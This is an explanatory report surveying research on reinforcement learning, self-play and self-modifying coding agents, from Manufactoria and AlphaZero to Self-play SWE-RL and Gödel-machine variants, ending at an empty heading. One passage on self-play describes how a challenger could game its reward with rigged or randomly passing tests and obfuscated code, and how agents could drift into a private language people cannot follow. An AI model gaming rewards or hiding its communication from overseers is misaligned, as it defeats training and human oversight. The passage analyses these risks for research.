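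The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model comes from code. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored marks on a tape. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have learned the solutions from existing code. In one family of problems, the program has to recognize tapes that contain a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

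Grading each program only as pass or fail achieved nothing, because no program passed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps, then stalled with almost no complete solutions. After they switched back to pass or fail, fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 more steps. Then the success rate jumped, and the final model solved all the test problems.

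This seems to be more than making an existing solution more frequent, although the base model may well have been able to write some of the parts, and the test problems belonged to the same family as the training problems. Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. That skill carried over to harder versions and to combinations of features that the model had been trained on separately, but it carried over poorly to cases that needed a different idea, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever.

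The table gives the share of problems that models solved at least once within the stated number of attempts:

| Training | Tasks | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics and code | Code | 1,024 | 63.1% | 60.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics only | Code | 1,024 | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| Sun and colleagues, partial credit first | Code, one family of puzzles | 128 | 0% | 100% |
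| Zhang, Lu and colleagues, plain | Mathematics | 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Cai and colleagues, plain | Mathematics | 256 | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Cai and colleagues, curriculum | Mathematics | 256 | 49.0% | 58.8% |

The claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base model is therefore fair for many plain training runs, but not true in general. Whether a model learns to solve new problems depends largely on whether training gives it some credit before it can solve them completely. All these experiments used small models and short training runs by the standards of the leading laboratories, so they are a poor guide to how far the largest models have moved beyond their base models.

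### Where the training curve flattens

Even when training works, each further gain tends to cost more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described this with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves per attempt after an amount of computing C, and R0 is that share at the start. A is the *asymptote*, the level the curve approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the amount of computing that produces half the total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

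Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1. At Cmid the model solves 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40 of the problems. With nine times as much computing, it solves 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + 1/9) = 0.56. Another elevenfold increase, to 99 times Cmid, raises the share only to 0.596. A plot of these scores would level off, and no amount of further training would take the model past 0.6.

But A depends on how people train the model. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision. It also rose when they changed the formula for the training step, used more problems in each step, allowed longer answers, or stopped repeating problems that the model had mastered. A larger model had a much higher asymptote, and overtook the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the computing. Many other choices mainly affected how quickly the score approached A. The asymptote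 is a ceiling for one combination of model, method and training problems, so a team that reaches it may still have easy ways to raise it.

The curve can forecast scores well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one mathematics run, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000 hours. In a run that combined mathematics and code, the scores for both subjects also followed their predicted curves. These forecasts were for scores on new problems of the same kind as those in training.

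Cheng and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting scores on other benchmarks. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to forecast scores up to step 350, by which point training had used nearly twice as much computing. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding.

Cheng and colleagues' estimates of A for LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style coding problems, show how uncertain such a ceiling can be. For the model trained on mathematics and code, A was 0.485 when they measured computing in processor hours but 0.380 when they counted training steps. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted A was 1, the highest value allowed. A formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises by the same amount each time computing doubles, fitted the coding scores nearly as well. They warn that a fitted A does not establish a long-run limit.

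The S-shaped curve also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. If developers add harder problems, including ones the model writes, the old estimate of A may no longer apply.

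## Models that set their own exercises

A model learns little more from a fixed set of training problems once it has mastered most of them. A model that wrote its own problems could keep making them harder as it improved. This is a form of *self-play*, in which a model trains on tasks or against opponents that it supplies itself. Self-play's most famous success was in board games.

### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

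In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network started with random weights. For any position, the network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. AlphaZero played against itself, and it chose each move by using these numbers to guide a search through possible continuations. The rules determined the final score, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then brought the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had preferred. A search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so imitating the search improved the network, and the improved network made the next search better.

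*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs, after four hours of training. It used 5,000 specialized processors to generate the training games alone. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings.

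The rules of chess determine the position after each move and who has won. In programming, an interpreter, which is software that runs code, determines what a program outputs for a given input, but not whether that output is what anybody wanted. For example, it can show that a program turns 3, 1, 3, 2 into 3, 1, 2, but not whether the program was supposed to do that. AlphaZero also always had an opponent of its own strength. Programming has no such opponent, so a model needs another source of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

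### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

One argument holds that a model can't learn anything new from its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, state it formally. Let P_t be the model's weights after round t, and let X be the ability it is supposed to acquire. In each round, the model generates exercises and answers from its weights and some random noise, and then trains on them. If neither step uses any other information about X, a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that

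I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X),

where I measures how much information the weights contain about X. Processing can lose information but can't add any.

The theorem is correct, but AlphaZero shows that it is a poor guide to what a model can learn. The rules of chess determine the best move in any position, so training could not add anything that somebody with unlimited time couldn't calculate from the rules. In this sense AlphaZero learned nothing, even though it went from playing random moves to beating Stockfish.

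*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines information for a learner with limited time. The definition uses the program that can predict the data within the time limit and has the smallest sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of this program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the learner can extract. The number of correction bits measures how much still looks random to the learner.

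Computation alone can increase both quantities. For example, a pseudorandom generator can stretch 128 random bits into a million. By the ordinary definition, the longer string still has only 128 bits of information. But Finzi and colleagues prove that a learner with limited time can't compress the output of a good generator much, so for that learner the string has nearly a million bits of information. This information is useless for training because it looks like noise.

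Other computations produce something a model can learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to look at a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, and predict the row after 48 steps. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had nothing left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as training continued. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the value of self-made exercises depends heavily on the process that generates them.

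The theory also suggests generating exercises with operations that are easy to do but hard to undo. Deleting a function from a large program, for example, takes a moment, but replacing it requires understanding the code that used it.

Part of the closed-loop argument still holds, because computation can't supply facts that the rules don't imply. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider a person with only a Python interpreter, who could master every detail of Python but would miss the much larger body of knowledge in real codebases. That person also couldn't work out how a particular shop calculates its discounts.

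### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this thought experiment. One language model played two roles, a *challenger* that set problems and a *solver* that tried to solve them. The challenger wrote a short program and an input for it, and Python ran the program to find the output.

In each exercise, the solver had to find a program's output, an input or the program itself. With the program that removes duplicates, it might have to work out the output for 3, 1, 3, 2, find a list that gives 3, 1, 2, or write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Python checked the answers. The challenger earned nothing if the solver always succeeded or always failed. Otherwise, its reward was the share of the solver's attempts that failed.

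All the exercises were about code, but the training also raised the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion weights, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The system beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples by 1.8 points on code and mathematics combined. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

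Zhao and colleagues describe the method as using no data, but this is true only of the final stage of training. The models had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code, which the first challengers drew on to write programs. The exercises were also small puzzles, much simpler than repairing a large program.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Wei and colleagues, at Meta and two American universities, took the exercises from real software instead. Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, starts with a project's complete code, called a repository, and the other software the project needs to run. The model gets no bug reports and isn't told where the tests are or how to run them.

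As challenger, the model explores the repository and submits five files:

- a change to the code that plants a bug
- a change to the tests that removes or weakens the ones that would catch it
- a list of the test files involved
- a script that runs the tests
- a program that turns the results into a list of passes and failures.

If the repository contained the function for removing duplicates, the challenger might delete the code that preserves the order, adjust the rest so that the program still runs, and delete the test that checks the order. The solver, which is the same model with different instructions, then receives the damaged code and the deleted test. The test serves as the specification because the solver gets no written description of the bug. The solver receives a reward of 1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise.

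Before a bug reaches the solver, software checks that it is real. The tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail after the challenger's change. Weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear. The software also restores the changed files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. Without this last check, the challenger could make a bug look bigger by changing unrelated files.

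The software also deletes the repository's history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before grading, so the solver can't pass by editing them. If a repair fails, the code it leaves behind can become a new exercise, with bugs that resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something.

Wei and colleagues started from a Meta model with 32 billion weights that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and trained it by self-play for 150 steps on 512 processors. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. They trained a second copy with the same repositories and settings, but gave it bug reports and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this copy throughout training. This is surprising because the benchmarks describe each bug in words, and only the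 second copy was trained on such descriptions.

Both benchmarks have many faulty tasks, but the faults affected both models, so they are unlikely to explain why the self-play model scored higher. People wrote the repositories and most of the tests in them, and these define the self-play game as the rules define chess. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn software engineering from rules alone.

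### Which parts of the method mattered

Wei and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or changed. A model that trained only on planting bugs became worse at repairing them. A model that trained only on repairs, using bugs saved from earlier self-play, improved less than one that did both. The researchers think this is because planting a good bug is useful practice and because a fixed collection of bugs doesn't change as the model gets better at repairing them.

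How much the solver learned also depended on the instructions for planting bugs. When the researchers just asked for bugs, the challenger tended to change a single line, for example by setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. It learned more when the challenger had to remove large pieces of code, and most when some of the bugs instead undid past changes recorded in the project's history. That history is another human contribution, because programmers had made many of those changes to improve the code.

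Rewarding the challenger for setting bugs of the right difficulty worked barely better than rewarding it just for passing the checks. Wei and colleagues suggest that a success rate based on eight attempts is too noisy, and that a single number contains little information about what made a bug hard. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about two points, so some of the smaller differences between versions may not be real.

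The difficulty reward is still important in theory, because it determines what a very capable challenger would learn to do. For a bug that passes the checks, the reward is

1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1, and −α if s = 0 or s = 1,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. A bug that fails the checks earns −1. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives these rewards:

| Successful repairs out of 8 | s | Challenger's reward |
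|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds in exactly one of eight attempts, but aiming for that is risky. If each attempt has a 1/8 chance of success, all eight will fail about 34% of the time, and the challenger will then get −0.8. For a bug that the solver repairs with probability p, the challenger's average reward is 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸. That average is highest when p is about 0.26, close to Wei and colleagues' rough figure of 0.2. The solver gets a higher reward when bugs are easier. Together, the two rewards are meant to keep the exercises near the limit of what the solver can do.

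### How the game can stall

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can keep winning only by playing better than its opponent. With enough computation, this pressure can push both players past human level. Wei and colleagues argue that the game between challenger and solver lacks this pressure. The challenger gets the most reward when the solver succeeds at a particular rate, and it can achieve that rate with exercises that teach nothing worth learning.

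The simplest trick is a test that ignores the code and passes at random a quarter of the time. Banning random numbers would not prevent this, because the test could calculate a number from the text of the solver's code and pass for a quarter of all possible numbers. It would make an exception for the original code so that the bug still gets through the checks. A challenger that couldn't change the tests could put the random failure in the program itself and make the whole codebase so hard to read that the solver could never find the failure and could do no better than leave the code alone.

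A challenger can also keep training the solver on one narrow skill forever. Suppose the solver gets one kind of small repair right 90% of the time. It will then fix a bug that combines 13 of them about 25% of the time. If practice raises the solver's rate to 95%, the challenger can combine 27 and bring the success rate back to 25%. The exercises keep getting harder, but they never include another kind of bug.

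These are theoretical possibilities, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their model did any of this. They note that even a superintelligent challenger might not find such tricks if it didn't know its situation. But a challenger could drift into a narrow habit during training without planning to.

Wei and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers should base the exercises on large and varied collections of real code, keep the challenger close to its original instructions, and avoid using self-play to improve a model's use of language unless the model also keeps learning from human language. Without human language to learn from, two copies of a model could drift into a private language that suits the game but that people can't follow.

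The second remedy deliberately limits how far self-play goes, whereas AlphaZero gained from playing as much as possible. Wei and colleagues call their method a first step toward superintelligent software agents, but by their own analysis, running the same game for longer would not be enough to get there.

### Drift in a long run on mathematics

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports such drift in a run far longer than most. The solver had to write proofs for 3,323 mathematics problems in the language Lean. For each problem it had not yet solved, the challenger wrote an easier, related one as practice.

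When the challenger's reward depended only on difficulty, its problems gradually became strange. More than 80% eventually required a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. The statements to be proved also grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver solved more of these exercises than before, but practising on them helped it less with the original problems.

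To fix this, the researchers added a *Guide*, a copy of the starting model that scored each exercise for clarity and relevance to the unsolved problem. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward. With the Guide, the exercises stayed about as short and simple as the originals. After 200 rounds, the solver, which has 7 billion weights, had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion weights solved in four attempts each. The comparison favors the small model, because it had produced 6.3 million outputs by the time it caught up, many of them attempts at these same problems, while the large model had made about 13,000 attempts.

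Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for ordinary reinforcement learning, and estimated a ceiling 7% higher with self-play than with reinforcement learning alone. The Guide contributed little of this gain, since the ceiling was 67.1% of the problems with it and 65.5% without it, and the estimates can vary by about 1.1%. Showing the challenger the unsolved problems mattered more. Without either the unsolved problems or the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

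The challenger also had to keep learning. When Bailey and colleagues froze it, the solver soon mastered every exercise the challenger could set. The solver could make training fail too. With one common training method, it came to give nearly the same answer each time it tried an exercise, so it solved each exercise either always or never. The challenger gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

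Self-play has no limit in principle, but here the fitted curve levels off with about a third of the problems unsolved. The method also relied on people, who supplied the target problems and repeatedly read the challenger's exercises to improve the Guide's instructions. Applying it to code would be harder. In Lean, the checker needs only the statement of a problem, but a challenger that sets programming problems would also have to write the tests, which could be wrong.

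### Improvement followed by decline

Some models get worse as self-play continues. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for 15 rounds on exercises it set itself. Its accuracy in mathematics peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by round 15. Its accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, fell less, from a peak of 59.10% in round 6 to 51.70% at the end.

They also ran several published methods for 15 rounds on mathematics, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero, in which the model's most common answer stands in for the correct one, and R-Diverse, which tries to keep the exercises varied. All of them declined:

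| Method | Subject | Best round | Best accuracy | Accuracy in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | Mathematics | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| Plain loop | Code | 6 | 59.1% | 51.7% |
| Absolute Zero | Mathematics | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | Mathematics | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | Mathematics | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

The largest drop, in the plain loop in mathematics, seems to have happened because the model's solutions became less varied. In eight attempts at each problem, the model found an average of 2.64 different correct solutions in round 4 and 1.41 in round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. Bad grading is an unlikely cause, because the loop compared the model's answers with the true ones.

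One reason is that exercises can look varied when they aren't. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of two problems, one about chickens and rabbits and the other about cars and wheels, that need the same calculation. R-Zero penalizes similar wording within a batch, so the challenger can avoid the penalty by changing the story or reusing exercises from earlier rounds. R-Diverse instead turns each problem into a short program that solves it, and compares that program with those from all previous rounds. In Li and colleagues' tests, also in mathematics, R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds, while R-Zero stalled or declined after three. Wang and colleagues' longer run suggests that this postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it.

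In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) gave the challenger a bonus for problems from neglected areas of mathematics. Compared with five other self-play methods, the resulting model had the highest score on six of seven mathematics tests. But the 128 areas were derived from about 12,500 existing problems, so the bonus could not direct the challenger to a kind of mathematics missing from those problems.

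Wang and colleagues' remedy includes a rule for stopping. After each round, they train a very small language model on that round's exercises and answers. If it can predict the next round's exercises and answers almost as well as those it was trained on, the loop is producing little that is new. Stopping when this happened twice in a row would have given an average accuracy of 46.3% across six methods, compared with 39.0% in round 15. Stopping when the main model's score on a set of held-out problems no longer rose would have done slightly better, at 47.0%. The new rule is therefore mainly useful when no such problems are available.

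Learning could continue after that point with new material from outside. When Wang and colleagues added human-collected problems that resembled the ones the model got wrong, its average mathematics score rose by another 2.1 points. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar early plateau in two other small models, whose mathematics scores rose until the third round and then barely changed or fell. It also finds that most self-play research covers subjects where software can check the answers.

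The evidence of decline comes mostly from mathematics and small models, and the one result on code used short exercises. Improvement from self-play on real repositories may last longer, because each new repository adds material the model did not write. Wei and colleagues' model was still ahead of the model it was compared with after 150 steps, but that run is too short to show when it would plateau.

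## Agents that rewrite their own code

Self-play changes a model's weights but not the human-written software that runs the loop. In the strict sense, self-modification means that a system edits the program that will produce its next edit. For example, a coding agent that can change a file only by rewriting the whole file could build a tool that replaces single lines, then use that tool for its next change to its own code. A search for faster kernels doesn't count, because the kernels aren't used to write later kernels.

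### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program has two parts, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a *utility function*, the quantity the program should maximize. It looks for a rewrite and a proof that making that rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the program makes the change, which may also replace the proof searcher.

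If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. The proof therefore also has to show that waiting would be worse than rewriting now, so the machine can't get stuck by accepting the first small improvement.

Such proofs are feasible for some changes. For example, a machine could prove that a new sorting routine returns the same output as the old one in fewer steps. But whether a line-editing tool would help a language model depends on how billions of weights respond to it and on which tasks people bring, and nobody has axioms for either. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some useful rewrites have no proof at all. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in those cases either. That seems wrong about engineering, where people routinely adopt unproven improvements after testing them.

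### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with perfect axioms, a machine of this kind has trouble approving a successor that reasons as well as it does. Suppose machine A could replace itself with B, which will also change itself only after proving that the change helps. A can't work out all of B's proofs in advance, so it needs a general principle that any change B proves helpful really is helpful. If B uses the same axioms as A, A would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

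In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. If a formal system that includes enough arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that could prove this principle for every S could therefore prove 0 = 1. So if A is consistent, it can prove that B's conclusions would be true only where A can already prove those conclusions, which defeats the purpose of building a successor to discover new things.

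An agent A can approve a successor B with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But B would then need a still weaker successor, and each generation could prove less. Adding an axiom to A which states that its old proofs are sound makes A stronger, but the new A has the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked on the theory of safe AI, called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

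The obstacle applies to machines that require proof. A system that relies on good evidence instead can adopt a successor as strong as itself, just as a company can hire a programmer without proving that she never makes mistakes. But the system gives up the guarantee that made the Gödel machine attractive.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They deliberately started from a very simple agent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds of a kind of evolutionary search:

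1. Software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children.
2. Another model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive even if it scores below its parent.

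The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could view and replace particular lines, and they made several attempts at a task, then chose among them. These changes also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. One run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

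The researchers ran two controls. In one, the original agent made every edit, instead of the improved agents. The other kept no archive, and each working child replaced its parent. In the public logs, which Rong He analyzed in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the best scores were 39% for the first control and about 23% for the second.

The logs also show that a typical edit repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. If the agents were learning from the failure that prompted an edit, the edit should repair that task more often than other tasks the parent had failed. Across 145 edits, the edit repaired that task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

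Rong He then simulated the runs with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help. Selection alone raised the simulated best score to a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation used measurements from the same runs, so it shows only that selection would be enough to produce the gains. If selection alone produced them, the gains would still be real, because the archive keeps good edits and can abandon bad ones, but no agent would need to understand its own faults.

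### Huxley and Mendel: better choices of parent and evidence

Researchers at KAUST, a Saudi university, changed how the search picks parents. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) judges an agent by its whole family. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 60, while agent B solves 10 of 20 and its descendants 45 of 60. A has the better score, but A's family succeeds 40% of the time and B's 69%. The Huxley machine draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

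Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f)),

where s and f are the family's successes and failures and κ controls how much chance matters. It edits the agent with the highest draw, so B usually wins, but families with few results still get a chance. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a theorem behind this design: under certain assumptions, knowing each family's true potential would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

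*Beneath the Surface* (2026) offers some independent support for judging an agent by more than its own score. It found that current scores predicted further improvement better than chance on coding tasks but worse than chance on general ones.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept Huxley's rule but changed the evidence behind each edit. Because a single failure may be an accident, the system can show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, so the agent can look for a fault they share. It can also show the agent how one from another family handled the same task. These records are already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

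Both machines used the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and made 200 test attempts and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, Huxley raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and Mendel raised it to 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Huxley raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and Mendel raised it to 78.3%. Mendel's lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks and could be luck, but its 15-point lead on Polyglot is harder to dismiss as luck. Removing either kind of comparison cut Mendel's Polyglot score to below 80%.

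Mendel's success fits Rong He's finding that the Darwin machine learned little from single failures. In a separate experiment, Rong He had a small model revise its own instructions after seeing one failure and the correct answer. The model fixed that failure 52% of the time and other failures 27% of the time. But the revisions lowered the total score by 19 points on average, often because they dropped a rule about how to present answers. When Rong He planted mistakes in the instructions, similar revisions raised the score by about five points, so feedback seems to help most when there is a definite fault to find.

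### Improvement without test scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong, Schmidhuber and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a method that removes programming tests from the self-improvement loop. In each generation, the agent's model proposes seven improvements and builds each into a separate copy of the agent. It then reads the seven results, works out which changes are compatible, and builds those into one new agent. Simple checks confirm that the agent runs and that its tools work, but it attempts no benchmark tasks until the search is over.

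The researchers ran all three methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from the same starting agent. The Darwin and Huxley machines used 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to guide their searches, and the table gives final scores on those tasks and on two other benchmarks:

| Method | Test attempts | Hours | Cost | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
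| Darwin | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

On SWE-Bench Pro the three are less than two tasks apart. On the other benchmarks only ELITE clearly improved on the starting agent. One reason may be that selecting agents by their scores also favors lucky ones. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates that a system that tries 99 changes with no real effect, and accepts any that beats its best score so far, will accept about four. Its score will appear to rise by 2.5 times the typical random error, so if that error is 3 points, the false gain is 7.5 points.

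ELITE's records suggest another reason for caution about all these results. In one run, the starting agent scored 60%, and six of the first seven edited copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. Almost any sensible edit added about 20 points, so much of the rise came from fixing an unusually bare agent. The rest of that run raised the score only from 81.7% to 86.7%. Still, ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, from 71.7% to 83.3% with Claude Opus 5.5.

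The simple checks turned out to be essential. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4%, slightly worse than the agent they started from.

### Getting better at improving

An agent that solves more tasks has improved, but it may be no better at producing further improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving agents, since editing an agent is itself a programming task. The evidence for this in the logs is limited. Rong He found no sign that edits by better agents raised scores more. But on SWE-bench, 49% of edits produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. The original agent's rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code it had to edit became less like its own.

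A rising curve doesn't show whether the agent has become a better editor, because the agent and the thing it edits change together. In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, agents A and B both score zero, and any editor would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If an early editor works on A and a later one on B, the later editor looks eight times as good, although the two are equal.

A *swap test* addresses this by giving the earlier and the later editor the same starting agent and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. Chen and colleagues surveyed research up to October 2026 and found 26 studies of recursive self-improvement that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four of which included this test.

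*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with essentially this design. The Darwin machine could not edit the procedure that decides what to improve. A hyperagent combines the program that does the task with the program that makes the edits, and it can change both. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin machine had. The researchers also evolved them on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

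They then moved the evolved editors to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze them. Each editor had 50 rounds to improve a grading program that started at zero:

| Carried over from the earlier jobs | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task program only | 0.10 |
| The editor only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that an editor can get better at editing and that the skill can carry over to a different subject. The evolved editors had built themselves a record of which changes had worked and a memory of their plans. However, the grading program initially scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the difference may be that the new editors fixed a formatting problem that the original editor failed to fix.

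The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers let the editors keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference within the margin of error. The experience sped up early progress but did not clearly raise the final score, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have found improvement that speeds itself up. The model, the tasks and the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

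The other experiments mostly test the first kind of improvement. Huxley uses a family score to guide its search toward agents with promising descendants, and the comparisons of Mendel and ELITE with earlier methods measure how well the finished agents perform. None of these experiments compares how well an early editor and a late one improve the same starting agent.

### Why the gains have to shrink

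Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out a short argument that self-improvement must level off. Suppose a program's quality is a number between 0 and 1, it starts at V₀, and round t raises it by η_t. The gains can't add up to more than the room that was left:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts with a score of 0.2 out of 1 can gain at most 0.8. It can therefore gain 0.01 or more in at most 80 rounds. The same reasoning applies to any smaller amount, so the gains must shrink toward zero.

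Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that an agent whose model has fixed weights W can reach at most a quality V*(W), whatever scaffold the model constructs. Rewriting the scaffold can bring the agent closer to this limit, but only new weights can raise it. Progress toward the limit need not be steady, because a new tool may put many more changes within reach and let the agent improve faster for a while without retraining. The researchers therefore want safety audits to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights.

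The mathematics is correct, so the question is whether the premises hold.

### Is there a fixed maximum?

A benchmark score has a maximum of 100%, but many things people want from software have no such limit. Suppose an agent doubles a program's speed in every round, and we score the program by 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times as fast it is as the original. The scores are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. The gains halve each time, as in the argument, even though the program's speed keeps doubling. Hardware would eventually stop the doubling, but that limit is separate from the shrinking gains in score. Similarly, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the score but removes nine out of ten failures.

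So a program can become much more useful even as its gains on a bounded scale shrink. We also can't tell from the bound how many rounds a program needs to get near the maximum or how good it would be there. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the similar point that proving there is a limit on what self-improving agents can compute does not show that their future gains will be small.

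The argument also assumes that quality rises in each round, which a test can't guarantee. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop can accept one update after another while the agent gets worse. For example, an agent might be able to solve 20 tasks, but too slowly to meet the benchmark's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates it scores 10, but it can solve only 10 of the original 20 tasks. The paper recommends occasionally retesting with a longer time limit.

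### Does a frozen model set a ceiling?

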